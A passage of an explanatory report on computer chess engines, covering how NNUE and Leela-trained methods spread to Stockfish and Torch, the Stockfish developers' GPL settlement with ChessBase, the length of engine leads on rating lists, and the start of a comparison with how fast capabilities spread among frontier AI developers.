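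Other developers could copy NNUE much more easily than AlphaZero because they had its source code and trained networks, and could run both on computers they already owned. Komodo's developers added an NNUE network to their closed engine and called the result Dragon. ChessBase went further with Fat Fritz 2, which was Stockfish with a different network.

### Learning from another engine's scores

The first Stockfish networks were trained on the scores that a moderate-depth search had given to millions of positions. In this form of distillation, a fast network learns to estimate immediately the score that a slower search reaches by looking several plies ahead.

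Programmers have used this to argue online that self-play from random moves had to be done only once. By their rough figures, replacing a bad network with a good one gains about 200 rating points, and adding search gains about 1,200. A bad network with search is then about 1,000 points stronger than a good network without it, enough to score 99.7% in a match, so the good network can learn from it. Once somebody has trained a network from random play to near the top, everyone else can learn from the resulting games with little computation, perhaps for a decade.

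Latecomers can skip the first and most wasteful stage of training, but a network trained on a fixed set of scores can only approach the quality of those scores. To keep improving, its developers have to put the new network into a search, produce better scores and train again, which is the same loop that AlphaZero ran.

Stockfish's history suggests that even one round from random play was not necessary. In 2020 its old evaluation function, which people had written and then tuned on Fishtest for years, could act as the bad model in the argument. Combined with search, it was used to train a network that was about 90 points better. But training that network took little computing only because volunteers had already donated years of computing to improve the old function.

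Since then, Leela has become a teacher for Stockfish. The rescoring behind Stockfish 19 is part of a simple process:

1. The developers collect positions, each with a score from the engine that produced it.
2. A strong Leela network gives every position a new score, which replaces the old one.
3. The training program adjusts the weights of Stockfish's much smaller network until its scores come close to Leela's.
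4. The new network has to beat the current one on Fishtest.

Leela's network is too slow for Stockfish to use during a game, but the developers need its score for each training position only once. Rescoring also makes the scores consistent, which helps because positions from many sources would otherwise have scores from different engines. The release notes don't show how much of version 19's improvement came from the rescoring. The developers also gave Stockfish's network new inputs describing pairs of pawns, removed a second, smaller network, and began to train with the same rounding of weights that the finished engine uses.

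DeepMind's method therefore reached Stockfish without any DeepMind code or data. The volunteers behind Leela rebuilt the method from the papers and trained networks with it. Stockfish's developers then transferred what those networks had learned into their own engine, which uses a different search and a different kind of network. Both projects are open, so neither had to extract anything in secret.

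Small groups outside the engine projects benefit as well. Hamara and three other computer scientists at Baylor University trained a network on 5 million positions scored by Stockfish, using only six graphics cards. Searching only five plies ahead, the network reached a rating above 2500, roughly grandmaster level. They measured this against versions of Stockfish limited to a set strength, so the figure isn't comparable with the public rating lists.

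### Torch, a closed engine built with open tools

Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced a closed engine named Torch in July 2023. Andrew Grant, who led the work, said a year later that the company needed a replacement for Komodo to run features such as game reviews, puzzles and computer opponents.

The team had gained its experience largely on open engines. Chess.com's *Announcing Torch* lists Grant, who wrote Ethereal; Finn Eggers and Kim Kåhre of Koivisto; and Jay Honnold of Berserk. All three engines are open. It also lists Michael Whiteley and Dietrich Kappe of Dragon. Larry Kaufman and Mark Lefler of Komodo advised the team. The team trained the networks with a program from the Stockfish project and tested changes with OpenBench, Grant's open system, which resembles Fishtest.

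They also used open data. In *Enlighten Your Analysis With Torch, The New Top Engine*, Chess.com says some versions of Torch use networks partly trained on data that the Leela team publishes under an open database licence. According to Dot Esports, the team said Torch's source code was "an original effort with no code being used from any other engine". Outsiders can't check this because the code is private, but nothing in the public record contradicts it, and experienced developers with these tools would have had little need to copy.

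Torch overtook Leela in Chess.com's fast tournaments in less than eight months, but it never caught Stockfish. In June 2024, Grant announced in *End of the Torch Experiement* that the company had stopped work aimed purely at strength. He had been the only full-time employee on the project and had spent much of his time on other things. He saw "no real value" in making Torch stronger unless it could pass Stockfish by a margin that people would notice without massive testing. He also said he could no longer justify working on OpenBench in company time, so the end of a closed project slowed work on an open tool that other authors used.

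Users at home have never been able to download Torch. Grant thought that releasing it would do the company very little harm, but that he would be annoyed if people reverse-engineered it for the 10 or 20 points they might add to Stockfish. His guess is the best available estimate of how much Stockfish could have gained from Torch's secrets, and although he has an interest in the answer, it is modest.

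New versions appeared after 2024, and Torch entered TCEC, whose organisers at Chessdom introduced it as a possible finalist. In February 2026 a forum member replying to *Torch 4* (Jjaw, 2026) described the fourth version as private, commercial and available only to well-known testers. A month later Tang (2026) wrote in *The Real #2 Chess Engine* that the open engine Reckless had passed Torch by more than ten points on most rating sites, though Torch still beat it in Chess.com's own championship. Another member reported that Torch's development had stopped. When Tang asked Grant whether he would return to making it stronger, Grant replied, "No plans at this time."

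## What could a software licence enforce that tournament rules could not?

The ICGA could keep Rybka out of its championship but could not stop its sale, whereas copyright holders can stop sales. ChessBase sold two engines containing Stockfish code, Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6, without giving buyers the source code, which Stockfish's licence requires. Two Stockfish developers sued in 2021, and in November 2022 ChessBase agreed not to distribute any Stockfish code for a year.

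### What ChessBase was selling

Albert Silver, who wrote for ChessBase's news site, trained neural networks to run inside existing engines. In 2018 he entered one in TCEC under the name DeusX. According to *Fat Fritz 2 is a rip-off*, a joint statement by the Stockfish and Leela teams and the free chess website Lichess, DeusX was the Leela engine without significant changes, and Silver had trained its network with the Leela project's own scripts. In 2019 ChessBase sold a later version as Fat Fritz, in a €79.90 package. The statement describes this engine as Leela too, with a new name, new author credits and a few different default settings. The product description called it "an AlphaZero clone" and did not mention Leela.

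Fat Fritz 2 went on sale in February 2021 for €99.90. It was Stockfish with a new network, whose first layer had 512 sums for each king instead of 256. Silver wrote in *Fat Fritz 2* that he had trained the network on some four billion positions scored by the original Fat Fritz, and he thanked the Stockfish team. The sales text, ChessBase's *Fat Fritz 2.0* (2021), acknowledged that the engine was based on Stockfish 12, but also advertised it as "The new no.1". An article promoting an interview with Silver said that he had started "almost completely from scratch".

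ChessBase supported the claim with a match of 1,552 games, in which Fat Fritz 2 beat Stockfish 12 by 286 wins to 99, a lead of 42 rating points. The comparison was unfair because Stockfish 12 was five months old. In its notes for version 13, the Stockfish team described Fat Fritz 2 as a copy of a very recent development version, so some or all of the 42 points may have come from improvements that Stockfish's developers had made since September. According to the joint statement, independent tests rated the Stockfish versions on which Fat Fritz 2 was based higher than Fat Fritz 2 itself.

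Joost VandeVondele, Stockfish's maintainer, listed the changes to the code as the engine's name, its authors and a few parameters. In *Statement on Fat Fritz 2*, he wrote that the matching source code appeared only after the team had told Silver he was violating the licence, and that the network's weights did not appear.

Houdini 6, Robert Houdart's engine, was older, and ChessBase had sold it since 2017. ChessBase's launch announcement, *New* (2017), called it the strongest chess program on the market without mentioning Stockfish. Houdart had credited Stockfish on his own website, but only for ideas and techniques.

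Then someone anonymously posted what they said was Houdini's source code. A Lichess developer who inspected it for Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1* found custom parts by Houdart, but also more than 1,000 lines that were plainly Stockfish's. Some comments referred to Stockfish and its predecessor Glaurung by name, and one began "To compile stockfish". Because a leak of unknown origin is poor evidence by itself, the Stockfish team also gave the court evidence that a program compiled from the leaked code behaved like the Houdini on sale. The ICGA's panel had no such comments for the disputed versions of Rybka.

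### How a user loses the GPL

Copyright reserves copying, changing and distributing a program for its authors. The GPL gives everyone permission to do these things, on conditions, and section 8 sets out what happens to people who break them. Under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007), which Stockfish uses, it works like this:

1. Besides offering the source on the same terms, anyone who distributes a modified version must mark it as modified and include the licence text.
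2. Anyone who distributes the program in some other way loses the permission automatically.
3. A first offender can get it back. If a copyright holder has never before notified them of a violation "for any work", and they put things right within 30 days of the notice, the permission returns for good.
4. A repeat offender who stops gets the permission back only provisionally, and the copyright holder can end it for good.
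5. After that, downloading a fresh copy of the program does not bring a new licence. Nothing else permits distribution, so every further sale infringes copyright.

In its first letter, the Stockfish team asked ChessBase to comply with the licence for Fat Fritz 2 and any other product containing Stockfish code. ChessBase then released Fat Fritz 2 SE, which included the licence text and source code. Six weeks after the first letter, the team sent another about Houdini 6. The team told ChessBase that it had lost its licence through repeated violations and had to stop distributing Stockfish in any form, and did not ask for the source code.

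The team could do this because step 3 includes the words "for any work", so ChessBase could not claim a new 30-day grace period by pointing out that Houdini was a different product. Customers who had already received copies kept their licences under section 8.

Without a rule like this, a company could sell a closed derivative until someone noticed, then publish the source and do the same with its next product.

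### The case in Munich

Letters and negotiations took four months. ChessBase recalled the Fat Fritz 2 DVD and stopped selling Houdini 6, according to Stockfish's *Our lawsuit against ChessBase*, but did not accept that it had lost the right to distribute Stockfish. In July 2021 Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, two of the engine's leading developers, sued at the Munich I Regional Court. They asked the court to bar ChessBase from distributing Stockfish in any form and to order it to pay their legal expenses, according to Stockfish's *Public court hearing soon!* (2022).

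The judge, Elke Schwager, heard the parties on 4 July 2022. She gave no ruling but confirmed that the developers could terminate the licence. A Lichess developer who attended reported that the judge was convinced Houdini came from Stockfish and told ChessBase it would have to prove otherwise. Lichess was an ally of the plaintiffs and had signed the statement against Fat Fritz 2, but the later settlement is consistent with its report.

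Her main doubt was about which versions and which code an order would cover. A German court order has to be clear enough for a bailiff to enforce, but Stockfish's code changes all the time, and Romstad and Nicolet had written only part of it. German judges also have to encourage a settlement, and Schwager asked both sides to try to reach one before a further session on 20 March 2023.

Matthias Wüllenweber, ChessBase's chief executive, admitted in Lichess' *Full Matthias Wüllenweber Interview* that the first release of Fat Fritz 2 had violated the GPL, and said the company had "frantically scrambled" to fix this within days. He regretted boasting about the project on the website and not telling the Stockfish team about it, but pointed out that the packaging had credited Stockfish from the start.

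He defended the product's originality by citing ChessBase's contract with Silver. It allowed publication only if the engine beat the original in matches by a reliable margin, because "You can't beat something if you clone it." But a copy with one improved part can beat the original. The test also fails if the engine is matched against an old version of the original.

Wüllenweber argued that Houdini and Stockfish used the same ideas and that Houdart had expressed them "in his own words". Vasik Rajlich had defended Rybka similarly. The argument may hold in court for some of the code samples, but it can't explain a comment about how to compile Stockfish. Wüllenweber found it ironic that ChessBase had to defend another man's code and guess his thinking. Copyright law allowed this because ChessBase was distributing the program, whoever had written it.

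When asked why ChessBase would not give up Stockfish, he said that the team's public reaction had hurt and that competitors were also making money from the engine. He also wanted to keep using it and perhaps contribute to its code.

### What ChessBase agreed to

The parties settled on 7 November 2022. These are the terms, according to the Stockfish team's announcement, Lichess' *Settlement Reached in Stockfish v ChessBase* and Doggers, in *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim*:

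- ChessBase conceded that Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6 had violated Stockfish's licence.
- It would not distribute Stockfish, modified or unmodified, until 7 November 2023, though existing customers could download their purchases again. After that date it would get its licence back.
- It would put a notice about the licence and the settlement on all its web pages about the two products.
- It would appoint a Free Software Compliance Officer and list its products containing free software on a public website, with source code where the licences require it.
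- Its advertising would credit Stockfish, and any comparison of strength would be truthful, provable and against current versions.
- Any network it offered for use with Stockfish would come under the GPL or a compatible licence.
- If it broke the agreement, it would pay a penalty to the Free Software Foundation Europe.

The plaintiffs did not receive damages or the legal fees they had requested from the court. The parties named the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that enforces free-software licences, to check and approve ChessBase's future source releases.

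The ban was short, but it meant that ChessBase could not include the strongest engine in the world in its new flagship program, ChessBase 17, due on 23 November. The case ended in a settlement that binds only the parties, so no German court has ruled on how far a few of a large program's authors can withdraw the licence for all of it.

### What the GPL cannot reach

The GPL restricts only copying and adapting that would need copyright permission anyway, so it leaves Stockfish's methods free for closed engines to use.

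The law is much less clear about a programmer who rewrites a whole engine in new code. In *Fabien's open letter to the community*, Letouzey said he knew of no legal problem with Strelka, although he compared it to a translation of Fruit. A forum member named Rasjid replied that a translation, even into another computer language, can be a derivative under the GPL. Rasjid had a point, since a translator of a novel writes every word himself and still needs the author's permission. But Letouzey was speaking of algorithms, and as a programmer rather than a lawyer.

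The licence also leaves a gap for online services, because letting people use a program over a network without giving them a copy does not count as distribution under the GPL. A company could improve Stockfish, run it on its own servers and sell the analysis without publishing the modified code. The GNU Affero GPL, a related licence, has special requirements for use over a network, but Stockfish does not use it.

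Network weights are harder to classify. Fat Fritz 2 first had its network embedded in the program file, which Wüllenweber himself called "A clear violation". ChessBase then moved the network to a separate file. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network published with the source was not the one customers had bought, and played worse. The GPL doesn't extend to separate and independent works that merely come on the same disk, so a company could argue that a network is separate data. The Stockfish team could answer that the engine can't evaluate a position without one. The settlement decided this for ChessBase by contract, but whether the GPL covers network weights in general is still an open question.

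The GPL has even less control over training data. Under section 2, it covers a program's output only if the output itself contains enough of the program to count as a covered work. A chess score is a number and contains none of Stockfish's code, so someone who trains a closed engine on billions of Stockfish's scores almost certainly has no obligations to the project under the licence.

### The licence and the tournament rule compared

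| | ICGA against Rajlich | Stockfish developers against ChessBase |
|---|---|---|
| From the first disputed release to the outcome | 5½ years | 5 years for Houdini 6, 21 months for Fat Fritz 2 |
| From the formal complaint or suit to the outcome | About 4 months | 16 months |
| Who judged the evidence | A panel that included rivals, then the ICGA's officers | A judge, who gave her view but no ruling |
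| Evidence of what the accused program contained | Compiled versions | Published source for Fat Fritz 2, leaked source for Houdini 6 |
| Penalty | Loss of titles and a life ban | A year without distributing Stockfish |

The ICGA was quicker once it had a complaint, but the Stockfish team got its most practical results, the recall and the end of Houdini's sales, before it sued. ChessBase had to take the team's letters seriously because a court could order it to comply.

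The court procedure was also fairer to the accused. Both sides had lawyers, the judge had no stake in a competing chess program, and the developers had to produce strong evidence before she shifted the burden of proof. In the Rybka case, by contrast, Rajlich's competitors helped decide how to interpret his silence.

The ICGA's heavier penalty had less effect outside its own events. Platz (2020) argued in *10 years Houdini* that the ICGA had devalued its championship by disqualifying the strongest program, because the public would not accept the winner as the real champion. The article was written for ChessBase, which had sold both Rybka and Houdini. TCEC took over the role of determining the real champion.

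A licence helps only if the copyright holders are willing to act and can find someone to sue. IPPOLIT's developers used false names, so nobody could send them a legal letter. The Stockfish developers were volunteers who relied on the community for money and advice, and Letouzey had left computer chess before he heard about Rybka. Tournament organisers can act without a copyright holder or a lawsuit, and they can also refuse copying that is legal. The GPL lets anyone enter a renamed Stockfish in a tournament, so the organisers have to decide whether to accept it.

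### Derivatives in today's tournaments and rating lists

TCEC's organisers wrote a rule for neural-network engines after the trouble over DeusX. As quoted by a computer chess forum member in *Will TCEC need to rewrite their rules?*, the rule required at least two of an entry's three parts to be unique: the code that trains the network, the network with its weights, and the engine that runs it.

AllieStein, which reached the final in October 2019, showed how much the definitions mattered. Its engine, Allie, used code from Leela to run the network. In *My failed attempt to change TCEC NN clone rules* (2019), a Leela developer who posts as crem estimated that 90% of the changes that had strengthened Leela in the past year were in that code. Competing against projects that reused it, he wrote, "means competing with yourself". Dietrich Kappe, who trained networks for several engines, replied that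 machine-learning researchers treat differently trained networks as different models. Chris Whittington agreed with crem, and said he had not released his own network engine because one person could not match the speed of Leela's code.

The dispute then moved to training data. In October 2020 a forum member complained in *Dangerous turn* (2020) that TCEC let entrants train networks on Leela's data but not on Stockfish's. Birchfield reprinted the following season's regulations in *TCEC has no rules regarding engine uniqueness or data training* and found nothing in them about either subject. Entry was by invitation, so the organisers could exclude any engine without defining a clone. They still value originality, and when they introduced Torch for season 29, Chessdom described it as "built from the ground up".

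Rating lists are mostly more relaxed. Banks says in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (25th July)*, the 2026 update of one of the main lists, that the testers usually mention any controversy about an engine in its notes. In 2023 a forum member counted two open Stockfish derivatives among the more than 500 engines on that list and saw no reason to object because the GPL permits them.

Another list's *General Rules* exclude any engine that is more than 55% similar to another, unless it is about 100 rating points stronger than the engine it came from. Fat Fritz 2 would have failed that strength requirement even on ChessBase's own figure of 42 points.

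Since 2025 testers have had a newer problem that has little to do with copying from a famous engine. Chess Engines Diary's *New Chess Engine Testing Policy (Starting Jan 1, 2026)* (2025) announced stricter handling of new entries after a flood of engines, many of them written by AI. The site's testers had produced a basic engine in under three minutes. The new engines are weak, but testing each one takes computer time that could go to stronger engines.

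## How long did leading engines stay ahead, and what ended their leads?

Rating lists are the best record of who led computer chess, and by how much. From 1995 to 2002 the leader changed almost every year. Shredder then led for about three years, Rybka for five and Houdini for nearly three. Komodo, Stockfish and Houdini took turns in first place until 2018, and Stockfish has won every TCEC final since July 2020.

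### The leaders since 1995

No single list covers the whole period. The SSDF, the Swedish volunteer group, began in 1984, and CEGT only in 2005, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. CCRL also goes back to 2005. The table therefore uses three measures:

- Up to 2005, the leader is normally the engine on top of the SSDF list at the end of the year. The gap is its margin over the engine it replaced, on the same processor, in the ratings that Sandin and Haworth (2020), in *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund*, published.
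- For Rybka and the first Houdini period, the gap is the largest to the second engine in the CCRL updates cited below.
- From December 2013, the leader is the TCEC champion, and the gap is the rating difference implied by its best score in a final.

| Leader | On top | Gap (points) | Code | Who ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MChess Pro 5 | End of 1995 | About 0 | Closed | Rebel |
| Rebel 8 | End of 1996 | 33 | Closed | Hiarcs |
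| Hiarcs 6 | End of 1997 | 10 | Closed | Fritz |
| Fritz 5 | End of 1998 | 41 | Closed | Chess Tiger |
| Chess Tiger 12 | End of 1999 | 43 | Closed | Fritz |
| Fritz 6 | End of 2000 | 14 | Closed | Chess Tiger |
| Chess Tiger 14 | End of 2001 | 26 | Closed | Shredder |
| Shredder 6 | February 2002 | About 0 | Closed | Fritz |
| Deep Fritz 7 | End of 2002 | 43 | Closed | Shredder |
| Shredder 7 to 9 | 2003 to 2005 | 32 | Closed | Rybka |
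| Rybka 1 to 4 | December 2005 to about the end of 2010 | 150 | Closed | Houdini, which drew on a reconstruction of Rybka 3 |
| Houdini 1.5 to 3 | Early 2011 to late 2013 | 96 | Closed | Komodo and Stockfish |
| Komodo | December 2013 to May 2014, December 2014 to December 2016 | 24 | Closed | Stockfish, both times |
| Stockfish | May to December 2014, December 2016 to December 2017 | 38 | Open | Komodo, then Houdini |
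| Houdini 6 | December 2017 to April 2018 | 21 | Closed | Stockfish |
| Stockfish | April 2018 to May 2019 | 70 | Open | Leela Chess Zero |
| Leela Chess Zero | May to October 2019, April to July 2020 | 24 | Open | Stockfish, both times |
| Stockfish | October 2019 to April 2020, and since July 2020 | 67 | Open | Leela in 2020; nobody since |

AlphaZero is missing because DeepMind never let anyone outside test it.

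The early leads were small, and people remembered them as larger. Ed Schröder recalled that Rebel 8 had led by 65 points, about twice its margin over MChess Pro 5 in the table. In January 2003 ChessBase, which sold Fritz, wrote in *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003) that Fritz had been on top "for about four years now", but eleven months earlier its *Shredder tops the ratings lists* (2002) had reported Shredder in first place, three points ahead of Chess Tiger.

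### Rybka's lead, worked through

Rybka started with a much larger margin than any of these engines. On the SSDF's Athlon processors, Rybka 1.2 was rated 96 points above Shredder 9. The German magazine CSS found almost the same lead in 2006. When it added Rybka 1.1 to its list, the difference between the top and bottom engines grew from 224 points to 318, so Rybka was 94 points above the previous leader, Fruit 2.2.1.

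Four updates of the CCRL list, by CCRL (2007), CCRL (2008), Banks (2008), in *CCRL update (22nd August 2008)*, and CCRL (2009), follow the lead from there. All the figures are for engines running on four processors:

| Date | Rybka version | Nearest rival | Gap | Predicted score for Rybka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | 2.2 | Zap!Chess Zanzibar | 59 | 58% |
| June 2008 | 2.3.2a | Naum 3.1 and Zappa Mexico II | 55 | 58% |
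| August 2008 | 3 | Naum 3.1 and Zappa Mexico II | 150 | 70% |
| May 2009 | 3 | Naum 4 | 76 | 61% |

For August 2008, the Elo formula converts the 150-point gap into a predicted score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−150/400)) = 0.70, or 70 points from 100 games. The gap nearly tripled in two months because Vasik Rajlich released a new version, then halved over the next nine months because Naum's author released one too. Any single figure for a lead therefore depends heavily on the month in which it is measured.

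The time a rival needs to reach the leader's earlier strength is a steadier measure. Rybka 2.3.2a came out in June 2007. Naum 4, a closed rival, was on the CCRL list by 26 December 2008 (CCRL, 2008), and was rated 23 points above Rybka 2.3.2a in CEGT's November 2009 ratings, posted by Schüle. So Naum needed at most 18 months to catch up with that version.

How long Rybka 3 stayed ahead after its release in August 2008 depends on which engines count as rivals. Houdini 1.5a beat the newer Rybka 4 in the TCEC final of February 2011, 30 months after Rybka 3's release, but Houdini drew on IPPOLIT, and so probably on Rybka 3 itself. The SSDF did not list Houdini. On the SSDF's Q6600 machines, Rybka 3 is rated 3194 and Stockfish 3 is rated 3202, making it the first Stockfish version tested there that was clearly stronger. *The grand unified rating list 2013-05-12* (Lejeune, 2013) includes Stockfish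 3 in its pooled ratings, so Stockfish took about 57 months to overtake Rybka 3 by this measure. That figure is too high, because the SSDF tested few of the versions in between.

Later leads can be timed only roughly. In March 2013 Houdini 3, then five months old, was 105 points above Stockfish 2.3.1 on the CCRL blitz list. Stockfish gained about 120 points on CCRL in the following year, so it probably equalled Houdini 3 early in 2014, around 17 months after Houdini 3's release. Stockfish 15 was released in April 2022. In Schröder's test of January 2026, its rivals Reckless, PlentyChess and Obsidian scored better against the newest Stockfish than Stockfish 15 did. A rival therefore overtook Stockfish 15 within 45 months of its release, and possibly sooner.

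### Leaders that stopped improving

Three of the longer leads ended after the leader had almost stopped getting stronger. Shredder, for example, gained 16 points on the SSDF's Athlon processors between 2003 and 2005, from 2796 for Shredder 7.04 to 2800 for Shredder 8 and 2812 for Shredder 9. Then Fruit and Rybka passed it.

Rybka's case is clearer because CEGT tested each version on four processors. Rybka 3 was 116 points stronger than Rybka 2.3.2a, released 14 months earlier. Rybka 4 came out 21 months after Rybka 3, and in June 2010 Schüle measured a gain of 42 points. The SSDF list shows a gain of only four. IPPOLIT's source code was public for the last year before Rybka 4 came out, so rivals had a way to reach Rybka 3's level just as Rajlich's progress slowed. Rajlich might have kept first place despite IPPOLIT's release if Rybka 4 had been another 116 points stronger.

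Houdini also stood still before Stockfish overtook it in 2018. Komodo is a counterexample, since its developers kept improving it and still lost.

### Faster computers or better programs?

Most of the leads in the table are due to software, because the testers ran the rivals on equal hardware. Separating the effects of software and hardware on progress over decades is harder. Engines in 2020 were far stronger than engines in 1996, but they also ran on far faster machines.

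The SSDF's records allow an estimate, because the group often tested the same engine on an old machine and a new one. Here is one leading engine for each change of machine, with ratings from Sandin and Haworth:

| Old machine | New machine | Engine | Old rating | New rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 90 MHz | Pentium 200 MHz | Rebel 8 | 2341 | 2413 | 72 |
| Pentium 200 MHz | K6-2 450 MHz | Fritz 5.32 | 2500 | 2557 | 57 |
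| K6-2 450 MHz | Athlon 1.2 GHz | Chess Tiger 14 | 2640 | 2716 | 76 |
| Athlon 1.2 GHz | Q6600 2.4 GHz, four cores | Rybka 3 | 3072 | 3194 | 122 |
| Q6600 2.4 GHz, four cores | Ryzen 1800X 3.6 GHz, eight cores | Stockfish 9 | 3444 | 3484 | 40 |

The five hardware changes add up to 367 points. From Rebel 8 on the slowest of these machines to Stockfish 11 on the fastest, the rating rose by 1,217 points, from 2341 to 3558, so hardware accounts for about 30% of the gain and software for about 70%. The choice of engine matters somewhat. Stockfish 9 gained 40 points between the last two machines, while the 12 engines that the SSDF tested on both gained 45 on average.

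Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, using ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength, leaving only 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. Deep Blue's designers had used a similar rule to plan their machine, expecting 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

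The two estimates conflict even for the same machines. By clock speed and cores alone, the Ryzen is 320 times as fast as the Pentium 90. At 242 points for every factor of ten, that should be worth about 600 points, but the SSDF's tests found 367. Thompson and colleagues compared programs that each ran on the hardware of their time. Software improved over the same decades, so they attribute to hardware much of the gain that came from better programs. Their article cites a study in which a modern engine on a 100 MHz computer from 1994 would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, whereas Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second to reach that level.

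The SSDF estimate probably errs the other way, by overstating software's contribution. Modern engines contain methods that, like null-move pruning, only work well on fast machines, and the calculation counts their whole benefit as software. In CRoberson's thread, Vincent Diepeveen pointed out that programmers tune an engine to the computer they have at home. Old programs also can't make full use of a new computer, since many could use only about 32 megabytes of memory to store positions. In 2000 Diepeveen matched his engine Diep against programs from 1997 and 1998 on equal hardware and was shocked at how badly they lost, but that test has the same problem.

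He also argued that nobody can measure a gap of more than 750 points, because the stronger engine wins every game. Under the Elo formula, an engine 750 points stronger should score 98.7%, but a tester would need a great many games to tell a 750-point gap from an 850-point one. The SSDF avoids this problem by matching engines of similar strength and linking the results in a chain, though errors can build up along it.

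### What the lists cannot measure

**Draws.** Stronger engines draw more often, and draws make the gap between engines look smaller by pulling the score towards 50%. In January 2026 the newest Stockfish played 3,000 games against Reckless, winning 670, losing 256 and drawing 2,074, which gave it a score of 56.9% and a lead of 48 points. In November 2009 Rybka 3 had drawn 31.7% of its games on CEGT's list, according to figures posted by Schüle. If Stockfish had drawn as rarely as Rybka 3 and won the same share of its decisive games against Reckless, it would have scored 65.3%, a lead of 110 points. Rybka's 150-point lead in 2008 and Stockfish's 48-point lead in 2026 are therefore less different than they look.

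A change of hardware can help one engine and do nothing for another. In October 2008 Schüle compared the 64-bit and 32-bit versions of several engines. The 64-bit version of Rybka 3 gained 54 points and that of Zappa Mexico II gained 84, while Naum 3.1 gained five and Deep Shredder 11 lost three. Rybka's lead over Naum was therefore about 50 points larger on a 64-bit computer. Leela Chess Zero needs a graphics card, so its place on a rating list depends on which card the testers use. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) ranked it first, at 3610, though Stockfish was winning every TCEC final at the time.

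An engine's measured lead may have depended on its opponents. In a discussion of CEGT's ratings of September 2013, posted by Schüle, Larry Kaufman of the Komodo team noted that the rating lists and direct matches between the top engines seemed to disagree. A commenter on CCRL (2015) found a possible cause in the results against Critter, Fire and Rybka, where Stockfish performed 18 to 20 points below its overall rating and Komodo one to eight points below. Komodo may have played for a win more often against weaker engines, or the difference may have been chance.

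CCRL (2007) put a rating's margin of error at about 40 points after 200 games and 13 after 2,000. All the rating gaps before Rybka are within 50 points, so the order of some early leaders is uncertain.

A reader commenting on SSDF (2015) complained that the group listed Komodo 7 when version 9.1 was already out. Listing old versions can change which engine appears to lead. Komodo 11.01 topped the SSDF list at the end of 2017, but Stockfish 8, from 2016, ended up 30 points above it on the same machine.

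Rybka led for either five years or seven, depending on whether derivative engines count. It stayed first on the SSDF list until the end of 2012. On the CCRL blitz list of March 2013, Rybka 4.1 was fourth, 118 points behind Houdini 3 (Hair 2013, *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4*). Vitruvius, which its author built from IPPOLIT's code, was fifth, and a later Strelka was seventh. In 2010, before Houdini took the lead, the IPPOLIT successor IvanHoe was level with Rybka 4 in one small private test of endgame play (Wyngaarden, *New Rating List*).

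### Did openness or time change how long leads lasted?

The table is weak evidence on whether open or closed engines hold their leads longer. Only two open engines have ever led, both after 2013, so any difference may reflect the period or Stockfish itself rather than openness. Stockfish, which is open, has the longest run, at 77 months so far, compared with about 62 for Rybka, the longest-lasting closed leader. Apart from that run, no open engine has led for more than 13 months at a time, while the closed engines Shredder, Rybka, Houdini and Komodo all led for two years or more.

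Leads have not grown steadily shorter. They lasted about a year in the late 1990s, three to five years between 2003 and 2013, and mostly less than a year between 2013 and 2020. The current lead is the longest. Catching up with Rybka 2.3.2a took at most 18 months, with Houdini 3 about 17, and with Stockfish 15 at most 45. These times show no downward trend, but with only three figures, two of them upper limits, a modest trend would not be visible.

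The gap between the leading engine and the rest has shrunk. In March 2013 the tenth engine on the CCRL blitz list was 236 points behind the first. In September 2026 the tenth was 63 points behind on Banks's list for Chess324, a variant that shuffles some of the pieces at the start. Draws explain part of the narrowing, and the two lists test different kinds of chess.

Stockfish's long run proves that an engine can publish everything and stay first for more than six years, but it doesn't show that publishing protected the lead. By November 2026 volunteers had donated more than 20,900 years of processor time to Fishtest, and for version 15 alone the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept 200, according to Stockfish. Openness attracted that help, but the same computing power could have kept a closed engine ahead. No closed project ever had as much, and Torch, the most serious closed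 rival, had one full-time employee.

Stockfish may also benefit because some rating lists and tournaments do not count engines built from its code as rivals, and those engines are the most likely to pass it quickly.

Stockfish's lead is also thinner than its unbroken run of titles suggests. In Chess960, another shuffled variant, CCRL (2025) rated Torch nine points above Stockfish 17.1 in December 2025. CCRL (2026) had the new Stockfish 18 first by February 2026, but by September Reckless was eight points above it. All these gaps are within the margins of error. Stockfish has kept its titles by releasing a stronger version before any rival could build a clear advantage. Shredder and Rybka failed to release stronger versions in time in their last years on top.

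## How fast do methods and capabilities spread among frontier AI developers?

Rivals took about 17 to 45 months to pass particular versions of the leading chess engines. Competing AI developers have usually matched the best model on sale in less than a year.

The most capable AI systems are large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how it continues. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to the strongest models but keep the weights on their own servers, so customers can't inspect them. Other developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, which anyone can download.

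### Computing power or secret methods?

A developer can be ahead of its rivals because it uses more computing power or because it knows something they don't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using data on 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Thompson also co-wrote the earlier study that credited computing power with most of the progress in chess programs.

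They measured capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, corrected for lucky guesses. They estimated the computing power that went into training each model with a standard formula:

arithmetic operations = 6 × weights × tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often whole words, that a model reads. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights and learned from about 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The researchers then fitted one equation to all the models:

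ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(operations) + period + developer + remainder

Here *y* is the exam score as a fraction, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period term is the same for all models from the same span of months and represents progress shared by the whole field. The developer term is the same for all of one company's models and represents what that company does better than others. The remainder is specific to each model.

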